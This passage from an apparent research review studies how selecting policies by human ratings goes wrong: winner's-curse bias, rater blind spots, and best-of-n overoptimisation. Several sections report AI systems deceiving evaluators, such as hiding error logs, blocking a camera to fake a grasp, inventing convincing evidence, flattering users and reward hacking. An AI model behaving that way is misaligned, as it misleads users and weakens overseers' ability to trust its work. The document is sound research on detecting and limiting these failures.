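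Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the interpretation, pointing out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their gap was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, but the winner's curse requires only ordinary noise. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena makes the stronger objection that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. Finding the variant that is truly best is part of what a benchmark is for. Arena also criticises the simulation for drawing scores from a bell curve without modelling votes, but this applies to an earlier version of the paper.

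In a simulation based on real voting data, Arena found that testing 50 identical variants raised the best score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. Arena added that this bias shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. If a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes after release.

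Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The Gaussian formula roughly supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, the noise is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical variants would gain about 14 points by luck. However, the two Aya copies had wider margins of error than 3,000 votes would produce. If those margins were 95% intervals, the noise was about 11 points, and the best of 50 such copies would gain about 24.

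Arena's defence depends on thousands of votes per model and a steady supply of new votes. REvolve has about 25 appearances per policy and chooses its winner as soon as the last generation's votes are in. By the same formula, the highest-rated of 16 identical policies would gain about 124 rating points from luck.

### When the right policy wins

A search can choose the right policy and still report too high a rating for it. Suppose a search compares only two policies, one truly 70 points better than the other, and each rating has noise of 70 points. The better policy wins 76% of the time. It tends to lose when noise lowers its rating, so the searches it wins leave out many of its unluckily low ratings. In the searches it wins, its rating is on average 20 points too high, compared with 64 points for the worse policy when that one wins.

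Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their earlier figures, which had understated how much of this bias remains as the options move apart. The corrected figures are for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing equals the standard deviation of the noise, the best option wins 73% of the time and the winning score is too high by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first reported. When the spacing is twice as large, the best option wins 92% of the time and the winning score is still too high by 0.21 standard deviations. If the noise has a standard deviation of 70 Elo points, the winning scores are too high by about 38 and 15 points.

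Their remedy is to shrink each score towards a prior estimate. If all the policies share the same prior and the same amount of noise, this corrects the winner's rating without changing which policy wins. The correction still matters for REvolve, which can stop its search early once a policy's rating matches a human driver's. A lucky rating could end the search while the best policy found still drives worse than a person.

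## What do human raters get systematically wrong?

Collecting more votes reduces random error but does not change evaluator error, H − V. For example, if the camera only faces forwards, even a thousand evaluators will miss a cyclist the car brushes while changing lanes.

Raters can't judge what happens out of frame or leaves no visible trace. In a video of a self-driving car, for example, a cyclist may be outside the shot. Raters can also misread what they see, even when everything relevant is visible. They may think a car is slow because it is careful, when it has actually failed to detect the road ahead. And they can judge the driving accurately but prefer a gentle ride when the designer wants the car to keep up with traffic. A second camera would reveal the cyclist, and an expert might recognise the detection failure, but neither would change the kind of driving that raters prefer.

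### Comparing raters with coded scores

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes a small study that compares human ratings with coded scores for the same clips. Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies on 22 simulated robot tasks. They rated every clip for completion (how fully the robot achieved the task) and most clips for naturalness (how closely the robot's way of doing the task matched what they expected), both on five-point scales. The clips came in random order, and the raters didn't know which search had produced them.

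The two raters largely agreed about completion, but less about naturalness. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83 for completion, on the 24 clips both rated, and 0.54 for naturalness, on 17 clips. When the same person unknowingly rated a clip twice, the correlations were 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness.

Their agreement with the coded benchmark scores varied much more. In this table, both scores run from 0 to 1:

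| Tasks | Clips | Mean coded score | Mean completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm moves objects) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot arm cares for a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

If the scores followed bell curves, the raters and the code would put two random clips in the same order about 79% of the time on Meta-World, 62% on Assistax and 59% on HumanoidBench, compared with 50% for guessing.

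Over all 257 clips, the average rating was 0.46 and the average coded score was 0.47. These averages are close only because raters gave clips much higher scores than the code did on Assistax and much lower scores on HumanoidBench, and the two differences cancel.

The study is small, and its raters knew the tasks better than most people would. The correlation for Assistax is especially uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.76. The researchers also chose clips with a wide range of scores, but the last candidates in a reward search tend to be more alike, so raters would probably find them harder to rank.

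The raters' confidence only weakly predicted where their ratings would differ from the coded scores. The average gap between rating and coded score was 0.19 at high confidence, 0.32 at medium confidence and 0.27 at low confidence, and these figures are uncertain enough that the differences may be due to chance. Reviewing only the low-confidence ratings would therefore miss many of the disagreements.

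A low correlation between the raters' scores and the code's scores doesn't show which of them is wrong. The problem was mostly with the raters on Assistax and mostly with the code on HumanoidBench.

### What the video doesn't show

The Assistax tasks include feeding a patient, brushing their teeth and scratching an itch. The coded score is the fraction of time that the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a set condition. In the clips, the arm typically reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but from the camera's distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching anything. Some of the gap between 0.45 and 0.24 may come from how people use a five-point scale, since a rater might give full marks to a robot that is on target half the time. But generous scoring alone wouldn't change the order of the clips, so it can't explain the low rank correlation.

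Force is hard to judge by eye, so people rating a video can miss that a policy is pressing too hard. One scratching policy at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy still got a high reward from the reward function supplied with the task, but it got a low score on a separate coded measure that Assistax includes to represent human preferences.

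Replacing the raters with a vision-language model doesn't solve this. The model scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People inspecting the clips noticed, and the researchers rendered them again from a better angle. On high-scoring policies, the model's scores also differed more from the coded score than the human raters' scores did, by about 0.42 on average compared with about 0.23.

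The best-known example of a policy exploiting a camera's blind spot dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between short clips. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators picked clips that looked like successful grasps, and RLHF trained the hand to produce more of them. A reward search doesn't train its policies on the ratings, but it could still find such a policy among its candidates and keep it.

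### How a partial view changes the choice

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what happens when evaluators see only part of what a policy does. In its model, an evaluator sees a record of each run, such as a clip or a log, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. These evaluators want exactly what the designer wants and go wrong only when they fill in the missing information incorrectly.

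Let G be the true value of a run, and G_obs the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the record. The evaluator can overestimate or underestimate the run:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{obs} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{obs})$$

At most one of these is above zero for any run, so G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻. If H and V are the averages of G_obs and G over all of a policy's runs, then

$$H = V + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

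where the bars also mark averages over runs. Now suppose evaluators prefer policy A to policy B although B is truly better. Then H is higher for A and V is higher for B. This is possible only if A is overestimated more than B, or underestimated less, or both.

Lang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for policies trained on human feedback. They compare a policy that is optimal by the evaluators' expectations with one that is truly optimal. If each is optimal by only one of the two standards, the policy that looks best must show at least one of two failures:

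- **Deceptive inflation** means that evaluators overestimate the policy more than they overestimate the truly optimal one, and the policy looks better to them as a result.
- **Overjustification** means that evaluators underestimate the policy less, but the policy is truly worse, typically because it gives up some value to make its good work visible.

The definition of deceptive inflation depends only on these averages, so a policy can meet it without any intention to deceive. The arithmetic also holds for any two policies, including two that a reward search merely compares. In the example of the two invented cars, evaluators overrate car A by 10 points and car B by 1, which is enough to reverse the cars' order.

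Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant meant to install graphics software on a user's computer. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. The evaluator sees only the log, so an empty log could mean either that the assistant skipped the installation or that the installation failed with its errors hidden.

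Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure is worth −6 if the user sees the error and −8 if it stays hidden and causes trouble later. Half of all attempts succeed. An evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant skipped the job, so a silent log seems worth 0.25 × (−8) = −2. The options then compare as follows:

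| Assistant's choice | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −2 |
| Install and show errors | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 1 | 4 |

The best choice is to install the software and show any errors, but hiding them looks better to the evaluator unless the evaluator believes that more than 75% of silent logs hide a failure. Lang and colleagues calculated the threshold for their own version of the example. When they trained an agent on the choices of a simulated evaluator, it switched from hiding errors to showing them where the theory predicted.

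Overjustification comes from the opposite mistake. A second piece of software prints nothing when it installs correctly, and a suspicious evaluator takes the silence to mean that the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want. Similarly, a driving policy could stop for two seconds at every empty junction, which would show evaluators its caution but slow the journey.

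A training system can sometimes correct for evaluators' partial view if it is given information about what they see and what they assume about the rest. Lang and colleagues gave a learning algorithm this information in four simulated tests, and it found the optimal policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In practice, someone would have to find out what each evaluator assumes about the unseen part of a run. Even that may not be enough, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so comparisons of logs can't show how differently the user values those two successes.

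### Errors that are in plain view

Raters can also be wrong about work they are free to inspect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check the output of language models from before and after RLHF training, without telling them which version had produced it. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

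In one task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own test cases.

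Wen and colleagues tried three training signals. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward came from code that checked whether a program passed its two easiest test cases. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

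Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators approved their output more often:

| Training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
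| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than guessing. The evaluators weren't being lazy, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs in the programming task. Errors increased for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the training signal.

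The evaluators' comments help explain what changed. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. One evaluator cited statistics it had made up as the reason for agreeing. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. For one problem, its program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set, so a search guided by that evaluator would have kept the worse program.

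Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal, rather than RLHF's optimisation method, caused the problem.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. They found that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check whether its answers were correct, so sounding convincing was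 almost the only way left to earn reward.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but they restored the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning therefore also made a difference. They didn't rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human evaluation. According to them, the original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often work with limited information too.

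The criticism weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the evidence about raters much less. The size of the effect in a well-built system remains unknown. The evaluators in the reading task did have the whole passage, and they still approved about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. So when an optimiser produces convincing mistakes, whatever the cause, people who have a few minutes to check will accept many of them. A policy in a reward search that happens to drive badly in a way that looks good would win undeserved votes for the same reason.

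### When people see what the code misses

On HumanoidBench, the raters had good reason to rate policies lower than the reward function did. For walking, that function gives points for staying upright, moving forwards at 1 metre per second and using little effort. Of the 67 learned policies the raters watched, 9 earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, but the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Some of these humanoids flailed wildly. Across all the walking and crawling clips, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident every time.

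To check that this wasn't a quirk of reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the humanoid hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned policies. If the designer wants a robot that walks, the raters' judgment is much closer to V than the coded score is, so the low correlation of 0.26 on these tasks is mostly due to flaws in the coded score.

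Ma and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem with Eureka. Its coded fitness measure for a running humanoid counted only forward speed. In a separate run, a person watched the humanoid after each round and said in everyday language what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward function accordingly. The researchers then showed 20 students who were not involved in the research two videos in random order, one of the humanoid from this run and one of the best humanoid from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, although it ran a little more slowly. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable.

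All 20 students judged the same two videos, so the study is good evidence about those two runners but provides little evidence about human feedback in general. Nobody measured how often either humanoid fell. Still, the students noticed a quality that the coded fitness left out.

Ratings also depend on what raters are asked. Of the 75 robot clips that got high marks for completion in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 11 got low marks for naturalness. If evaluators had been asked only whether the robot had done its job, those 11 would have counted as successes. In REvolve, evaluators choose the better of two clips, so each evaluator decides how much smoothness or speed should count.

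### When raters and designers want different things

Whether the students were right about the runners depends on what the designer wants. For a home robot, a steady gait is worth losing some speed, so the students' votes correct the coded fitness. The same votes are an evaluator error if the designer wants to win a race, even though the students saw both runners clearly.

Tastes also differ between raters. The two raters in the robot study agreed less about naturalness than about completion, but some of that disagreement came from each person's own inconsistency. A common correction for this inconsistency divides the correlation between raters by the correlation between one person's repeated ratings. The result is about 0.76 for naturalness (0.54/0.71) and 0.91 for completion (0.83/0.91). These estimates are rough because each figure is based on fewer than 25 clips, but they suggest that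 the two raters had somewhat different ideas of natural movement. If so, a search with other raters could return a different winner, even with unlimited votes.

The gap between what people approve of and what a designer wants has also affected a widely used product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that several changes had probably combined to cause this. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured agreeable answers and weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

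Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. More thumbs-up ratings from the same users would not have revealed the problem, because they were accurately reporting what they liked.

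## When does selecting harder make the true outcome worse?

A search that tries more candidates is more likely to find a good policy, but also more likely to find one that its evaluators badly overrate. Researchers usually study this trade-off with best-of-n, which draws n candidates independently from one source and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A proxy is any score that stands in for the true objective V, such as a measured rating or the output of a reward model. Selecting harder means raising n. Overoptimisation occurs when harder selection raises the proxy score but lowers V.

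### When it does no harm

An error that is the same for every candidate is harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant. This proxy ranks the candidates correctly, so a larger pool can only help. The same is true of any other distortion that preserves the order, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

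Uneven errors do limited damage if they are all small. Suppose every rating is within ε of V, with both on the same scale. Let w be the top-rated policy and b the truly best policy in the pool. Then

$$V_w \;\ge\; \hat{H}_w - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{H}_b - \varepsilon \;\ge\; V_b - 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, and the middle step holds because w has the highest rating. The winner is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best policy in the pool. For example, if no rating is off by more than 5 points out of 100, the winner is at most 10 points worse than the best policy. Adding candidates can't lower the best true value in the pool, so the new winner is also at most 2ε worse than the old one.

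However, ε must be at least as large as the worst error in the pool. In the example of the two invented cars, car A's rating was 18 points too high, so the bound allows a loss of 36 points, although the actual loss was 8. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a candidate with an unusually large error.

### How a rare flaw takes over

A small example in Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows how a useful proxy can become harmful. A generator has three possible outputs. The proxy is 60% true value and 40% a spurious feature that has nothing to do with quality:

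| Output | How often it occurs | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Flattering | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

On randomly drawn outputs, the proxy correlates strongly with the true value (0.88), because nearly all of these outputs are good or mediocre and it ranks the good ones higher. Its only mistake is to rank the rare flattering outputs highest, although they are the worst of the three kinds.

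Gans uses the example to study RLHF, but the example is easier to follow with best-of-n. The winner is mediocre only if all n draws are mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. It is flattering if at least one draw is flattering, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Otherwise the winner is good.

| n | Good wins | Mediocre wins | Flattering wins | Mean true value | Mean proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
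| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.762 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 0.537 | 0.635 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.400 | 0.640 |

Going from one draw to four almost eliminates mediocre winners. Each time a good output replaces a mediocre one, the true value rises by 0.3. The flattering output is still rare in a pool of four, so the mean true value rises to 0.844.

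A fifth draw slightly lowers the mean true outcome, because the winner of the first four is usually already good. The fifth draw replaces a mediocre winner about 3% of the time, which adds 0.0088 to the mean. It introduces the first flattering output about 2% of the time, which usually replaces a good winner and subtracts about 0.0092. Further draws mostly add chances for the flattering output to appear. With 19 or more draws, the winner is worse on average than an output picked at random. The mean proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only the proxy would not see the decline.

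Selecting harder can make the true outcome worse whether the proxy overrates rare outputs or common ones. Wahi describes five outputs with true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.31 when weighted by how often they occur. With a proxy that overrates the two rarest outputs, the mean true value of the winner peaks at 0.68 with 8 draws and falls below 0.31 by 112 draws. A second proxy gives its highest score to the output with a true value of 0, which makes up half of all draws. The mean true value of the winner then falls from the start, to 0.18 with two draws and 0.05 with four.

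### Four kinds of proxy failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divided proxy failures into four types, all named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) explains how each type applies to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when selecting for high scores also selects for noise, which is the mechanism behind the winner's curse. Independent bell-curve noise makes the winner's score too high, but part of the winner's lead is still real, so selecting harder doesn't make the true outcome worse.

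Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary candidates breaks down for extreme ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned from typical answers that longer is better. Strong selection finds answers so long that the extra length doesn't improve them. In a driving search, evaluators might rightly prefer cars that keep more distance from others, but only until the search finds one that keeps so much distance that it never merges.

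In causal Goodhart, the proxy depends on something that is correlated with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. Similarly, a smooth ride may be a sign that a car detects obstacles early, but the ride can also be smooth because the car detects nothing and never brakes.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. In REvolve, a policy could mislead evaluators only by accident, because policies never train on the ratings.

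### The founding experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called this the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared pairs of answers written by a language model, and 90,000 of these comparisons were used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

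The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had shifted the distribution of answers, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n, they calculated it from n alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

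$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own α and β. For best-of-n, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws well.

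The formula also implies that the gold score under best-of-n falls slowly after its peak, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. A pool of 112 has d = 1.93. If the gold score peaked there, a pool ten times as large would lose only about 7% of the gain. The score falls much faster in the three-output example, because a single flaw occurs in 2% of draws.

Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better results. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. REvolve's 1,400 judgements would be too few by this standard, although the threshold for driving clips could be quite different. REvolve avoids the problem by rating each policy directly instead of training a model to predict ratings.

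Reinforcement learning shifted the distribution much further than best-of-n did for the same gain. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. How far a method shifts the distribution is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does. Wahi proves that this distance limits how much the average error can grow. For best-of-n, however, the limit is larger than the full range of possible errors from about 20 draws onwards, so it gives no protection.

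Gao and colleagues also print the answers that scored highest on one small proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the top answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was a wordy definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many questions.

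The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which most people would call a mistake. This illustrates the experiment's main limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They measured only how far a proxy model departs from the model that labelled its training data. If human labels are wrong about what people want, that error is a further source of overoptimisation, which the experiment leaves out. In a reward search, it corresponds to evaluator error, H − V.

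### Rare but very large errors

Harder selection keeps helping when errors follow a bell curve and are independent of quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. They call an error distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. A bell curve is light-tailed because the chance of an extreme value falls quickly toward zero.

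Suppose the proxy score equals the true value V plus an independent error, and we select only candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed enough compared with V, the average true value of the selected candidates falls back to that of a random candidate as the threshold rises. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a huge error, so it is not evidence of quality. If the error has sufficiently light tails and V has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit.

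An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a driving search. As before, let the true ratings and the chance errors both have a standard deviation of 70 points. Now suppose 1% of policies, good and bad alike, also have a glitch that makes evaluators prefer them to every ordinary rival. The table gives the winner's average true lead over a random policy, for independent draws:

| Pool size | True lead without the glitch | True lead with the glitch |
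|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51 | 49 |
| 24 | 96 | 76 |
| 112 | 126 | 51 |
| 200 | 136 | 41 |
| 1,600 | 167 | 87 |

With the glitch, searching 112 policies gives a worse winner than searching 24. The larger pool has a 68% chance of containing at least one policy with the glitch, and if exactly one has it, that policy wins whether or not it drives well. The winner gets better again in very large pools because they contain many glitched policies, and the better ones among them tend to be rated highest. If the error were truly heavy-tailed, the winner would not improve again, because even larger errors would keep turning up.

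Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores. They tested one of the models on text written by a language model, and its scores looked roughly like a bell curve. On random strings of text, one model's scores also looked light-tailed, while the other's were ambiguous. They infer that the models' errors are probably light-tailed too. However, their result for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of quality, which they say is probably not true in practice.

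Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that if the noise follows a bell curve but is widest for the worst candidates, the top-rated candidate in a large enough pool can be worse than one picked at random. Suppose good cars have a true value of 60 and ratings that vary by about 5 points, while erratic cars have a true value of 40 and ratings that vary by about 30. About 5% of erratic cars will score above 90 and practically no good car will, so a car rated 95 is almost certainly erratic.

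### The shape of the curve

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe four ways the true value can change as selection gets stronger. In one, it rises throughout, as it does with a constant error. In another, it rises and then falls, as in Gans's example. In a third, it falls from the start, as with Wahi's second proxy.

The true value can also fall at first and then rise as selection gets harder. Suppose half of all cars are decent (V = 0.6) but plain, 48% are poor (V = 0.3) but showy, and 2% are excellent (V = 0.9). Evaluators rank the excellent cars first, the showy ones second and the plain ones last. A random car has an average true value of 0.46. The highest-rated of 4 random cars averages 0.37 because it is usually showy, and the highest-rated of 64 averages 0.74 because it is usually excellent. A designer who stopped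 after seeing the early fall would miss the later improvement.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve changes direction at most once, whatever the true values are. This looks too strong, because with the glitch the average true lead rises, falls and then rises again. Capping the true values at some high level wouldn't remove either change of direction.

Gui and colleagues give a more general account. They rank all the candidates that a generator could produce by proxy score and plot the average true value at each position, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top. Call this calibration curve Q(u). The average true value of the winner is then

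$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

All n draws fall below position u with probability uⁿ, and differentiating this gives the factor nuⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, this factor puts more weight on the top of the curve. For n = 112, the winner comes from the top 1% of possible candidates 68% of the time.

The formula implies that the true value V(n) can fall as n grows only if the calibration curve Q(u) slopes downwards somewhere, and that V(n) can't have more turns than Q(u). If higher-rated candidates are better on average at every level, selecting harder doesn't lower the true value. If the curve bends down near the top, the true value will start to fall once the pool is large enough. Gui and colleagues call the relation between score and quality in that region tail calibration.

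A flaw confined to the top 1 in 10,000 candidates would affect a search over 112 candidates only about 1% of the time, so a good result from that search can't show that a search over 100,000 would be safe.

### How often it happens with real scorers

Rise-and-fall curves also appear outside the experiment by Gao and colleagues. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports one for standard best-of-n with language models. But Gui and colleagues found such curves uncommon in the pools they tested, which had at most 256 answers per question.

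Their broadest test used a public collection with 32 answers to each question, written by four language models. Thirteen learned reward models scored the answers across five tasks. The true value was whether an answer was correct, which makes this a stronger test than one that relies on another reward model. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. All six exceptions were on one Python programming task.

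Some of these failures were large. With one reward model, accuracy peaked with the top-rated of 2 programs and was 5.9 percentage points lower with the top-rated of 32. With three others, choosing between even 2 programs lowered accuracy, and the top-rated of 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than a random program. One of these three models had 340 billion parameters, so size alone does not prevent the problem.

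In another test, Gui and colleagues collected 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Given both the question and the answer, no reward model showed a clear fall in accuracy as the pool of answers grew. When they gave one of the models only the answer, accuracy peaked with 4 answers and was 6 points lower with 256. The clear fall disappeared when they replaced the question with a blank in the same position, so the change in input format, rather than the missing question, may have caused the failure.

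They also found that tail calibration could predict when a smaller pool would work better, but ordinary ranking accuracy over all answers did about as well. In theory, a proxy can rank most candidates correctly and still fail at the top, but in these data the reward models that failed at the top were mostly also poor at ranking in general.

### What carries over to a reward search

The candidates in these experiments were all answers from language models, and the scorer was usually a learned model. In REvolve, the candidates are 112 trained policies and the scorers are people. The inequality behind the 2ε bound still applies, because it holds for any finite pool, however the candidates were produced. The best-of-n curves apply less directly, because they rely on the candidates being independent draws from one unchanging source.

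That assumption is most reasonable for the first generation, in which GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions from the same prompt. If 2% of its reward functions produced policies with a flaw that raised their ratings, the 16 would have a 28% chance of including at least one such policy. After that, high-rated reward functions become parents. If one flawed reward function is a parent of a quarter of the next 16, and half of its children inherit the flaw, the next generation would contain an average of two flawed policies from this parent alone, compared with 0.3 from 16 independent draws. A search like this could reach an overrated kind of policy much sooner than best-of-112 would.

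Only some errors spread in this way. If a policy got a high rating because it met weak opponents, its children inherit its code but are rated on their own clips, so they don't benefit from its luck. But if evaluators overrate a policy because of a camera's blind spot, its children can inherit the behaviour that the blind spot hides and be overrated too. Repeated selection should therefore concentrate evaluator error more than chance error. Children also inherit good steering code, however, so later generations could still be either better or worse by V.

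Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of having people supply fresh judgements for a new reward model in each round of reinforcement learning. By their formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by βd ln k. REvolve similarly collects new judgements in every generation, so the result suggests that these could help. However, Gao and colleagues derived the formula under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Fresh judgements from the same kind of evaluator would also repeat the same errors.

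REvolve's ratings are unlikely to contain enormous errors, because a single comparison moves an Elo rating by at most 32 points. But smaller errors can also do harm, as in Gans's example, where no score is off by more than 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erratic policies may be a more realistic danger. If a policy drives well in some clips and crashes in others, evaluators who happen to see only the good clips will overrate it. A policy that always drives moderately well is less likely to be overrated in this way. Whether ratings of driving clips are noisier for worse policies remains to be measured.

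Evidence from reward searches themselves is limited. The nine HumanoidBench policies had high coded scores but looked unnatural to raters. This shows that a proxy can fail among the highest-scoring policies in a reward search, but it doesn't show that a smaller search would have found more natural walkers.

The REvolve search is the closest test of harder selection on human ratings, because it chose policies without using the coded driving score. As the pool grew, that score rose and then levelled off, so there is no sign that harder selection made the driving much worse by that measure. But the score doesn't measure smoothness and comes from only two runs. Comparing successive generations also can't separate the effect of a larger pool from that of better reward functions.

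## Does testing the winner on fresh raters and new situations help?

Held-out evaluation scores the chosen policy with raters, clips or situations that weren't used to choose it. This removes the winner's curse from the policy's score, because the luck that helped the policy win doesn't carry over to new votes. The score still includes any mistakes that the new raters share with the old ones.

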